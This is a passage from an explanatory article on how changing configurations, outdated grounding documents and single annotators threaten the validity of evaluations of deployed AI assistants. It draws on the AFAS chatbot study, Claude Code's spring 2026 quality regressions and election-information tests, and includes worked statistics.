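# Threats to validity when evaluating AI assistants in use: changing systems, outdated documents and a single annotator

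## How assistants in use are evaluated, and one study that shows the three problems

Many companies and public bodies now use AI assistants to answer questions from customers or staff. Such an assistant combines a language model, which is a program that produces text, with software that gives the model passages from the organisation's own documents. Once people rely on it for real work, it is called a *deployed assistant*, and someone eventually has to find out how often its answers are right. An evaluation does this by collecting answers, having each one judged, and drawing a conclusion, such as that the assistant can work without supervision or that last month's update improved it.

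When a deployed assistant is evaluated, any of three problems can make the conclusion wrong, even if every calculation is correct. Operators keep changing the assistant while the evaluation runs. The documents it answers from may be out of date or lack the relevant page. Because expert time is expensive, often only one person judges each answer. Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) acknowledged all three problems in *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, a study of a customer support chatbot at the Dutch company AFAS Software.

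### From documents to an answer

A language model's training data contains little about the menus of one company's business software, and nothing about last week's changes to them. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant text and the model answers from it. Lassche and colleagues divide the process into indexing, search, prompting and inference, the step in which the model generates its answer.

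The operators index the *grounding documents*, typically help pages, manuals and release notes, in advance. They cut the documents into passages and store each passage in a searchable form. Usually, a second model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index does not reflect later changes to the documents until the operators rebuild it. If a writer corrects a help page on Tuesday and the next rebuild is on Friday, the assistant keeps answering from the old text for three days.

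The software turns each question into a list of numbers by the same method and looks for the passages whose lists are closest to it. A standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question's list *q* and a passage's list *d*, it equals (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Only the highest-scoring passages can contribute to the answer. Evaluators can test this search step separately. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of customer support with a collection of ten thousand documents, measures how well the top 75 search results cover the relevant documents and how relevant the top eight are.

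The software then assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. It usually contains the operators' standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages and the customer's question. A typical instruction is to use only the supplied passages and to say when they do not contain the answer. The model generates its reply piece by piece, normally with some chance in the choice of words. The same question can therefore get different answers even when nothing has changed, which is why McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, suggest running each case several times.

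Suppose a customer asks whether she can adjust a tax rate by hand. The search finds a help page that describes a button for this, and the model paraphrases the page faithfully, but the developers removed the button in the spring. All four steps worked as designed, yet the answer she receives is wrong. It is a *supported answer*, because it agrees with the grounding documents, but not a *correct answer*, which must be true when she receives it.

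An assistant's *configuration* is everything that determines its answers at a given moment: the model, its settings, the system prompt, the retrieval method, any tools and the documents. An operator can change any part of it without changing the assistant's name or appearance, and readers of an evaluation may never learn of the change. In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) examined 50 software engineering studies that used language models as research tools. They treat hidden configuration as a separate problem because researchers often omit the model version, the settings and the system prompt, even though these can alter the findings considerably.

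### Where the ratings come from

Evaluators judge an answer by checking it against an *answer key*. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a letter. Support questions call for free text, which may have no single correct output, as McKinney and colleagues point out. Evaluators then rely on structured judgement by another language model or by a person, called an *annotator*, whose own knowledge often serves as the answer key.

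The cheapest annotators are the employees who already use the assistant. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, human support agents annotate as part of their work, and reviewers then look for conflicts between the annotations and the replies the agents sent to customers. If an agent marks a suggestion as useless but then sends a very similar reply, the label is doubtful. Customers can rate answers too, but those who ask because they don't know the answer are poorly placed to spot a wrong one, and their ratings are likely to reflect how satisfied they felt.

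Separate expert panels cost more but find more problems. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent tested in an A/B test, where some users get one version and others get another over the same period. Domain experts assessed 747 interactions and found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of control interactions, against 9.3% with the new agent. The same team also tracked customer satisfaction after launch. The daily average stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 for four weeks, so steady that it would be hard to learn much about errors from it.

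Increasingly, the grader is a language model, called an *LLM judge*. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports on a deployed support system over a frozen 43-day pilot. It uses the majority verdict of three judges from model families other than the one that wrote the answers, because judges tend to favour their own family's output. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), analysts first annotated support conversations and wrote down their reasons, and an optimising program used those labels and reasons to revise the judges' instructions. The team then compared 11 variants of its agent in online A/B tests. An LLM judge of this kind applies the analysts' opinions, including their mistakes, to far more conversations than they could read, so the question of how far to trust human ratings remains.

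### Internal validity and its neighbours

The vocabulary for such doubts comes from the social sciences. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) use "validity" to mean the approximate truth of an inference. In this sense, conclusions drawn from a table of ratings can be more or less valid, but the table itself cannot. The same table may support one conclusion but not another.

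*Internal validity* is, loosely, the degree to which a study's result is due to its claimed cause. Shadish and colleagues word the question as "whether observed covariation between A and B reflects a causal relationship" from A to B. For example, an operator might install a new model in May, see the average rating rise from 3.4 to 3.9 stars, and conclude that the new model gives better answers. If the documentation team rewrote the worst help pages in the same month, those edits may have caused the rise, so the conclusion has low internal validity even if it is based on many ratings.

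Shadish and colleagues add that a treatment, the thing whose effect is being studied, is nearly always a package, and that an experiment tests the whole package. A new model, for example, may come with a rewritten system prompt and a longer limit on answers. Even a perfect comparison between April and May would then show only that the three changes together helped.

People often confuse internal validity with three other properties, which the same example can keep apart:

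- Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. An employee who gives an answer two stars on Monday and, having forgotten it, four stars on Thursday is an unreliable instrument.
- Construct validity concerns whether the measurement captures what its name promises. If employees hand out stars for a friendly tone, the May figures describe tone and say little about truth.
- External validity concerns whether a causal finding holds elsewhere. The new model may really have improved answers about Dutch bookkeeping and do nothing for a hospital's help desk.

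None of these guarantees the others. An employee who always deducts a star for long answers is consistent but may be measuring the wrong thing. Shadish and colleagues warn that a design choice which helps one kind of validity can hurt another. For example, randomised experiments often strengthen internal validity but weaken external validity somewhat. They place unreliability under a fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether two things vary together. Noise in either variable makes a simple correlation look weaker than it is.

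A threat to validity is a specific reason why an inference may be wrong. Their book lists several dozen, and four of them matter most for assistants in use.

*History* covers outside events during the study that could have produced the result. Examples are the rewritten help pages and the end of the tax season, if the hard questions stop coming in May. *Instrumentation* means that the measure changes while the thing measured stays the same. Shadish and colleagues mention a spring that weakens with use and observers who gain experience between measurements. An employee who has read two hundred chatbot answers may catch errors they would have missed in the first week, so ratings may fall even though the assistant is no worse.

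*Selection* is a difference between the compared groups that existed before the treatment. It can also arise within a single group whose membership changes over time. If employees rate every answer in April but only the irritating ones in May, the two averages cover different kinds of answers. *Reactivity* is people's response to the study itself. Employees who believe that high ratings will speed up the automation of their jobs might rate answers more harshly. Shadish and colleagues place reactivity under construct validity, because the ratings then measure the employees' view of the study as well as the quality of the answers.

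These categories are decades older than language models, but they apply to them with little difficulty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same framework for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. It lists model updates during the study as a specific threat to internal validity and advises researchers to pin the version, which means using the same one throughout. An outside researcher can sometimes insist on that, but it will be harder for a company whose chatbot is already in use and whose developers are paid to improve it.

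### The AFAS study

AFAS, whose support desk answers customers' written questions in Dutch, was in that position. Herman Lassche and Michiel Overeem worked in its product development department, and Ayushi Rastogi was at the University of Groningen. A chatbot built on the four steps above generated answers, but an employee had to check each one before it went to the customer, according to Fransen (2026), in *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers*, a university news report on the project.

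The researchers wanted to automate part of that check. A program that immediately flagged wrong drafts would spare employees from reading them closely, and Fransen gives an estimate of up to 15,000 working hours saved each year on straightforward questions. But nobody had written down what makes a support answer correct, so the team spent a day watching how support staff decided. They then tried to imitate those decisions in a metric, a formula that scores each answer using the company's internal documentation as its source of knowledge. The metric scores only answers to questions that call for a yes or no (can I adjust the tax rate by hand?) or for instructions (how do I adjust it?).

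To test the metric, Lassche and colleagues compared it with human ratings from the support desk. The employee handling a message could rate the truthfulness of the chatbot's answer from one to five stars. Employees chose which messages to rate, so the ratings are not a random sample of the chatbot's output.

Suppose one in ten of the chatbot's answers is bad, and employees rate half of the bad answers but only a tenth of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would rate 50 bad ones and 90 good ones, so bad answers would make up about 36% of the ratings, more than three times their true share. If employees were instead more likely to rate good answers, the ratings would make the chatbot look better than it is. The chatbot's error rate therefore can't be read directly from the AFAS star ratings.

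The researchers built the metric with 79 rated answers and tested it on 154 later ones, and the chatbot changed between the two batches. The usual practice in machine learning is to divide a single collection of examples into parts and keep one part for the test. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* does this with a split of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Keeping a part back guards against a metric that merely fits the examples it was built on. Testing on later answers does this too, but other changes in the meantime can also affect the result.

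| | Answers for building the metric | Later answers for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | 79 | 154 |
| Answers with one star | 22 (27.8%) | 32 (20.8%) |
| Rank correlation with human ratings, Dutch text | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation with human ratings, translated text | 0.30 | 0.37 |

A rank correlation describes how well two orderings match. It is 1 if the metric puts the answers in the same order as the employees' star ratings, 0 if the scores and ratings have no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. It ignores the size of the scores, so a metric that gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to answers with one, three and five stars has a perfect rank correlation, although its scores barely differ. McKinney and colleagues therefore distinguish correlation from agreement, which is whether two measures give the same value on the same scale.

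All four correlations in the AFAS study are positive and modest. The metric tends to score better-rated answers higher, with many exceptions, and according to the abstract it can identify wrong messages in 55% of cases. From the first batch to the second, the correlation fell on the Dutch text and rose on the translated text. The samples are too small to show whether these changes had a cause, such as a metric that had fitted the first batch too closely or the new version of the chatbot. Even if every rated answer had counted, the two Dutch figures would differ by only about 1.4 standard errors and the two translated ones by about half a standard error, which could easily happen by chance. The correlations include only the questions that the metric can score, so the uncertainty is greater still.

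A similar caution applies to the question that AFAS's managers would presumably ask first, which is whether the chatbot got better. One-star ratings became less common, which looks like progress. The shares are 22/79 = 0.278 and 32/154 = 0.208, a difference of 7.1 percentage points. For two independent samples the standard error of such a difference, roughly the amount by which it would vary from sample to sample through luck alone, is

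√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

= √[ 0.278 × 0.722/79 + 0.208 × 0.792/154 ]

= √[ 0.0025 + 0.0011 ] ≈ 0.060,

or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. It runs from a fall of almost 19 points in one-star ratings to a rise of almost 5. The data are compatible with a much better chatbot, an unchanged one and a slightly worse one, so they cannot show whether it improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.1 points, the company would have needed about 575 ratings in each period.

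More ratings would have reduced only the standard error. The formula assumes that answers entered each batch at random, but employees chose which ones to include. Even with 10,000 ratings and a tiny standard error, a drop in one-star ratings might still have come from employees who had grown tired of reporting bad answers.

Software engineering papers usually discuss threats to validity, and Lassche and colleagues name three. The first is that the chatbot was still under development during the research, so the answers used to build the metric and those used to test it came from different configurations. They argue that this change makes their findings more transferable.

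The second problem is that the documentation may be outdated or incomplete. The chatbot draws its answers from the company's documents, and the metric relies on internal documentation to check them, so a wrong page can cause the same error in both the answer and the check. According to Fransen's report, Rastogi advises industry that well-structured internal documentation and domain expertise deserve investment just as much as advanced models do, because even the smartest model cannot give trustworthy results without them.

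The third problem is the single annotator. At AFAS, only the employee handling a message rated its answer. Different employees could rate different answers among the 233, but no answer had a second rating to compare with the first. The raters were, however, experts who answer such questions for a living, and the metric was meant to copy how they decide.

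## What is being measured when the assistant keeps changing

The AFAS ratings cover more than one configuration of the chatbot, and ratings of most other assistants in use probably do too. Anyone who reports an error rate for such an assistant should be able to say which configuration produced the errors. Often they can't, because several companies can each change part of the assistant without telling the others.

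### The layers of a configuration

The table divides a configuration into seven layers. The provider is the company that runs the language model, and the operator is the company that builds an assistant on it. Sometimes they are the same company.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | Would an evaluator know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it turns text into a reply | The provider, or the operator by choosing another model | Only if each version has its own date or number |
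| Serving software | The programs that run the weights on the provider's computers | The provider | Rarely |
| Reasoning effort | How much intermediate text the model generates before it answers | The provider, the operator and, in some products, the user | Yes, if the evaluator sets it; a default can change unnoticed |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | The operator | Inside the company, by asking; outside it, seldom |
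| Conversation memory | The earlier messages that the software sends along with each new one | The operator | Only from tests with long or interrupted conversations |
| Retrieval index | The searchable passages from the grounding documents | The operator's writers and technical staff | Only if someone logs each rebuild |
| Tools | Other programs that the model can use, for example to look up an invoice | The operator, or whoever maintains the other program | Only if the logs record what each tool returned |

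An evaluator who works for the operator can ask colleagues about the lower rows, if they remember what they changed and when. The top two rows are harder to find out about because the weights and the serving software usually belong to another company. That company can, for example, store each weight with fewer digits (quantization), which makes replies cheaper to produce and may alter some of them, without changing the model's name. Journalists and academics who test an assistant from outside often know little more than its name and the date.

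Providers and operators announce some changes through a version number, a release note or a retirement date. An evaluator who reads the notice can compare answers from before and after the change. If a change is not announced, the evaluator does not know when to divide the answers and may not suspect that anything changed.

An evaluation can also go wrong even if no layer changes, when the evaluator tests one configuration and users get another. For example, a company might test its assistant on an internal server that still holds last month's index. Dividing the answers by date does not help, because both configurations are in use at the same time.

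### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, began to report that it had become worse. Some found it less intelligent, while others found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes these problems to three separate changes.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes worked for so long that the interface appeared to have frozen. The company announced and explained this change in a message inside the product. It affected people who used Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 and kept the default, as most did even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Users said they preferred the more intelligent default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

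The second change, on March 26, affected conversation memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. To make resuming faster, Anthropic wanted the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so the model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made the earlier edits. The bug affected only users of the same two models who had left a session idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

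On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It wanted to make Opus 4.7, which it released the same day, less wordy, but the instruction also reached users of the two older models. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the assistant's code worse. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

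The dates overlap. Someone who used Opus 4.6 throughout and never touched the settings would have met the following sequence.

| Dates in 2026 | Days | Default effort | Memory bug | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | 22 | medium | no | no |
| March 26–April 6 | 12 | medium | yes | no |
| April 7–9 | 3 | high | yes | no |
| April 10–15 | 6 | high | no | no |
| April 16–19 | 4 | high | no | yes |

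A colleague who had manually set the effort to high and never left a session for an hour would have noticed no change until April 16. Two people could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports of the same product on the same day. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

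Its tests failed to prevent the three changes for different reasons. They did measure the tradeoff of medium effort, which slightly reduced intelligence but made waits much shorter on most tasks. The mistake in that case was misjudging what users wanted, which a test of coding ability cannot determine.

The memory bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and employees' daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, which implies that many of them had been using a different configuration.

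The length limits went through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider range of tests than before. On one of these tests, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each fell by 3%.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Anthropic does not say whether it means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score, but suppose the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with separate samples of tasks, a tester needs about

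*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

tasks under each prompt. Giving both prompts the same tasks can reduce the number considerably, because differences in difficulty between tasks then largely cancel out. It is also possible to find a drop that isn't there. The more evaluations a company runs, the likelier it is that one of them falls by chance, and Anthropic mentions only one that fell. That it fell for two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two results are not fully independent if the tasks were the same.

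InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Users can detect a change in behaviour from such logs even when they cannot see which layer was responsible.

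They may also reveal changes that nobody has explained. According to InfoQ, users complained that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. The model an evaluator is testing can therefore change from task to task within one session. Another commenter objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. The scores may have been accurate when published, but a reader in April could not assume that they described the product on sale.

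### Testing a configuration that users do not get

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, through which other companies' programs send text to the model. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API every week that spring would have correctly found no decline there from these causes, even though Claude Code users would have been right that their assistant had become worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators pin the model version and send each case through the API as a separate question, so that earlier cases cannot influence later answers. Both steps make a test of a model cleaner. But the memory bug could only appear in a continuing conversation, so a test made of separate questions would have missed it. Evaluating an assistant therefore requires testing it with the memory, instructions and tools that its users have.

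A dispute over election information shows how hard it can be to settle such a mismatch afterwards. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, presented results for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that had commissioned a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The testers asked the services common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate statement, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rates differed widely by service. One in three of the voting answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten from ChatGPT.

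McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the findings for the US broadcaster NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies in that report. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said that the nonprofit did part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers separately and found them comparable.

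Anthropic's objection is plausible in general, since the Claude.ai website has its own default instructions. Aciman said the company had recently updated them to improve responses to people who ask for advice on how to vote, but the disputed error rate concerned facts such as registration deadlines. To establish that the interface caused the errors, Anthropic would need to show that the web version gets those facts right more often.

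The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence, but results described as "comparable" could still differ considerably. Suppose its researchers put 50 questions to each interface and found error rates of 33% and 20%. The standard error of the difference would be almost 9 points, so the 13-point gap would be only about one and a half standard errors. The researchers could fairly report no clear difference, yet a voter would have good reason to prefer the version with the 20% error rate. A convincing comparison would use the same questions on the same days and report the number of errors for each interface.

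Researchers have known about this difference between interfaces for some time. In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models on voters' questions and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They too used developer interfaces, and they warned in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

Evaluators can create the mismatch with a setting in their own software. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, re-examined a study of eight hosted models. The study's program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded any slower reply as a failed connection, which is probably why the first version of the study described two other model families as inaccessible. Sarkar then tested eleven models with a deliberately tight output limit of 1,500 tokens (pieces of words). Eight of them failed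 to return a usable answer, but all eight succeeded when the limit was 8,000. A table made under the tight limit would have ranked these eight models as useless because of a restriction that their ordinary users might never meet.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

An evaluator who avoids these problems still depends on the provider to keep the model stable. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked four of OpenAI's hosted GPT models over the 18 months to December 2025. Each time, they used identical prompts to ask for the same chemical compounds' band gap, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. They asked every question ten times and calculated the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight.

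For each model, they then took the evaluation whose error was furthest from that model's average. This largest difference was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a version given extra training on the task, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average error was 1.9 electronvolts, so its largest difference was about 0.8 electronvolts.

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change the provider made on November 20, 2024. They call the update undocumented, although they cite OpenAI for its date. It may not have been silent for a developer who followed the provider's notices, but a reader of a paper that says only "we used GPT-4o" could not tell whether the results came from before or after that date. They therefore advise researchers to report exact version names and dates.

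The three smaller figures are weaker evidence of change. Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in text generation may explain some of the variation. A maximum also tends to grow with the number of measurements. If an unchanged model's error varies a little from month to month, its most unusual month out of eighteen will probably look worse than its most unusual out of three. To separate real change from chance, evaluators need null runs, which are repeats with nothing changed.

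Sarkar met the same difficulty with open models. Anyone can download their weights, but the study used them through a commercial host. The models had to list the rules and conditions in a piece of text, and identical requests often produced different lists. For the least consistent model, on average only 39% of the items that appeared in either of two lists appeared in both. With this much variation, a silent replacement of the model would have gone unnoticed. Sarkar also could not verify that the host was running the weights that the model's name implied. Running the downloaded weights on one's own computers removes this doubt, at some expense, but the system prompt, the index and the tools can still change.

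The same host openly announced its most drastic change. On July 15, 2026, about a month after the measurements, it withdrew four of the eight models, and requests for them now return an error message with the retirement date. Nobody can repeat that half of the study through the host. The results for those models can still be inspected only because the raw outputs survive.

Answers can also drift for reasons outside the configuration's program code. Fortune (2025) reported on a study, led by Sarah Cen, of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 US election. The adjectives the chatbots linked with each candidate shifted during the campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers caution that news events did not necessarily cause such shifts. An assistant that searches the web may answer differently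 because the news has changed, so a change in its answers on a particular date does not by itself show that the model is new.

A fall in a test score can show that an assistant's behaviour has changed, but not necessarily that it has become less capable. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported, among other things, a steep fall in accuracy at recognising prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all the numbers in the test were prime. Whatever the number, the March version nearly always answered that it was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not. Always answering "prime" would score 100% on this test and always answering "not prime" would score 0%, but both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes.

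So the model's behaviour had changed a great deal, but its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, may not have changed at all. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about programming. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such code as unable to run, even if the code itself was sound. Their objection is strong when the aim is to judge progress in AI. It is less reassuring for an operator whose software passes the model's code straight to another program, because the new formatting marks will stop that program from working.

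### What a pooled score describes

Evaluators who know or suspect that the assistant changed often report one overall figure anyway. Number the configurations *v* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *p*ᵥ be the share of good answers from configuration *v*, and *w*ᵥ the share of all the judged answers that came from it, so that the *w*ᵥ add up to 1. The pooled score is then

*P* = Σ *w*ᵥ *p*ᵥ,

a weighted average. It always lies between the best and the worst configuration's score, and it need not equal the score of any configuration that ever ran.

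The AFAS ratings can serve as an example, if each batch is treated as one configuration. The pooled share of one-star answers is

(79/233) × 27.8% + (154/233) × 20.8% ≈ 23.2%,

which is the rate of neither batch. It also depends on how busy the raters were. Had employees rated twice as many of the later answers, with the same proportion of single stars, the pooled share would have been 22.2%, although no answer would have been any better.

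A pooled score can be nearly irrelevant to the assistant that people use next, because of how much weight it gives each configuration. If someone had tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 at its default settings, spreading the tests evenly over the 47 days from March 4 to April 19, 72% of the results would have come from the 34 days when medium effort was the default. Only 13% would have come from the six days when none of the three changes was in place, which is the configuration users returned to on April 20.

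*P* is the right measure if a manager wants to know what share of last quarter's customers received a wrong answer, because it averages over everything that ran that quarter. However, each configuration must be weighted by the number of customers it served. At AFAS, the weights depend on which answers employees chose to rate. A forecast for next quarter needs the score of the configuration that will be running then.

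### When the better version gets the lower score

Evaluating each version separately is not enough for a fair comparison if the versions received different questions. In Sarkar's table, two versions of a model called MiniMax scored 0.96 and 0.70 for the consistency of their lists, but the first score rests on three texts and the second on six, with only two texts in common. Both versions were perfectly consistent on those two, so the gap came entirely from the other texts and from which requests each version completed.

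Differences in the questions asked can even reverse the ranking of two versions. Suppose an operator replaces version 1 of its support assistant with version 2 and has 200 answers from each version judged.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 162 of 180 correct (90%) | 57 of 60 correct (95%) |
| Hard questions | 10 of 20 correct (50%) | 84 of 140 correct (60%) |
| All questions | 172 of 200 correct (86%) | 141 of 200 correct (70.5%) |

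Version 2 did better than version 1 on both easy and hard questions, yet its overall score is 15.5 points lower. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because 90% of version 1's questions were easy, compared with 30% of version 2's. Such a shift could easily happen in practice, for example if the operator put the answers to common questions on its website, so that customers wrote only about difficult cases, or if employees stopped rating routine answers.

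The 15.5 points can be split into two parts. If version 1 had received version 2's mix of questions, with the same success on each kind, its score would have been

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%.

The harder mix therefore lowered the score by 24 points, from 86% to 62%. Version 2 scored 70.5% on that mix, so the change of version raised the score by 8.5 points. Together, the two changes lowered the score by 15.5 points.

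A fairer comparison gives both versions the same mix of easy and hard questions. Across both versions, 240 of the 400 questions were easy and 160 were hard, or 60% and 40%. With those weights, version 1 scores 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, and version 2 scores 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. The size of the gap depends on the mix the evaluator chooses, but version 2 scores higher with any mix because it has the higher rate on both easy and hard questions.

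A significance test does not prevent this mistake. The crude drop of 15.5 points has a standard error of about 4.1, so it is nearly four standard errors from zero, and an operator could report a highly significant decline. The adjusted difference is 7 points in version 2's favor, but its standard error is about 5.2, mostly because version 1 answered only 20 hard questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +17. Version 2 may well be an improvement, although the evidence for this is weak, and its lower overall score is not evidence against it.

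The adjustment is only as reliable as the sorting of questions into easy and hard. Whoever sorts them has to do so without seeing how the assistant did, or "hard" may come to mean "answered wrongly". Even then, version 2's hard questions may have been harder than version 1's in ways the two labels do not capture. If a language model sorts the questions or grades the answers, its configuration also has to stay fixed. An operator that can still run version 1 can avoid the sorting by replaying the same recorded questions through both versions.

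## Whether change during a study makes its findings more general

An operator that replays old questions through two versions is trying to keep other changes out of the comparison. Lassche and colleagues regard the changes at AFAS as an advantage. In their view, the chatbot's continued development during the study "ensures our results are transferable across the evolving chatbot configurations". Their argument needs four premises:

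1. The researchers built the metric on answers from an earlier stage of the chatbot.
2. They tested it on answers from a later stage, after the chatbot had changed.
3. The metric still agreed usefully with the employees' ratings.
4. A metric that still works after one such change will also work after others.

The conclusion would be valuable to AFAS. Employees rate only a few messages a day, so rechecking the metric after each update could take weeks.

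### The case for letting the assistant change

A random split of the AFAS ratings would have put answers from the same weeks, based on much the same help pages, on both sides of the split. A metric could then do well by fitting the peculiarities of those weeks. Later answers are a harder test, and also a more relevant one, because AFAS will always apply the metric to answers written after the researchers built it.

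Freezing a live product also has a drawback. Developers of medical AI usually train a model, freeze it and then deploy it. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) consider this practice a poor fit for language models. They want to evaluate the whole system, including its users, its interface and the process for updating it. They note that "even when model weights are frozen, the system is not static", since the results also depend on how people use it. By this reasoning, a company that froze its chatbot for two months would be measuring a product it does not intend to offer.

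Rosenthal and colleagues still see a use for control groups. A trial can include a continually changing system as one arm and show whether patients did better with it than without it. It cannot show which version helped them, but the researchers think it unnecessary to separate the parts. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to keep the system, though an operator deciding whether to undo last week's update needs the separate results.

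The best precedent for the AFAS argument comes from animal research, where critics warn of a "standardisation fallacy" because making an experiment's conditions more uniform may make its results less applicable elsewhere. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* (Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues, 2019) compared two common strains of laboratory mice, which were randomly assigned to tests in the early morning, around noon or in the late afternoon. On several measures of anxiety and exploration, the strains differed in the earlier sessions but not in the afternoon, so a laboratory that tested only in the late afternoon would have missed those differences.

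The team then recombined the data into simulated experiments, three with one testing time each and three with two. Across 20 measures, the difference between the strains was more consistent among the experiments that mixed two times. Some of this consistency came from the design, because any two pairs drawn from only three testing times must share at least one. Even so, the study shows how variation can make a finding more general.

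The variation helped because Bodden and colleagues controlled it. They knew when each mouse took its tests, and they tested both strains at every time of day. At AFAS, all the answers used to build the metric came from the earlier period and all the test answers from the later one. The researchers saved the system prompt and the retrieved documents with each rated answer, and these make up a good part of a configuration. But they report results only for the two batches, each of which took weeks to collect and may contain several configurations.

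### What one transition can show

Going from the earlier batch to the later one gives a sample of one transition. Suppose, generously, that all updates are alike and that each has the same chance *s* of leaving the metric usable. The probability that the metric comes through *k* updates in a row is *s*ᵏ. With 95% confidence, *k* successes out of *k* rule out only those values of *s* for which this probability is below 0.05, so the lower limit for *s* is

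0.05^(1/*k*).

After one success, the lower limit on the metric's success rate is 5%, so the metric could still fail after 19 of the next 20 updates. After ten successes, the limit is 74%.

The metric's design suggests which updates could break it. One of its checks looks for menu items and buttons in the chatbot's answer and gives the answer one star if any of them is missing from the retrieved documents. It recognises them by their formatting, which the language model copies from the help pages. If AFAS switched to a model that wrote these names in plain text, the check would not recognise them and would miss any that were invented. A successful test on answers with the old formatting therefore does not show that the metric would work after such an update.

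Even the one success is uncertain. Roughly half of AFAS's messages are of the two kinds that the metric scores, so the later correlation of 0.28 on Dutch text was probably calculated from about 80 answers, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.47. The metric may have worked as well as it did on the first batch, where the correlation was 0.45, or it may have become almost useless.

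If the decline was real, it has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Reason to suspect it at AFAS | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
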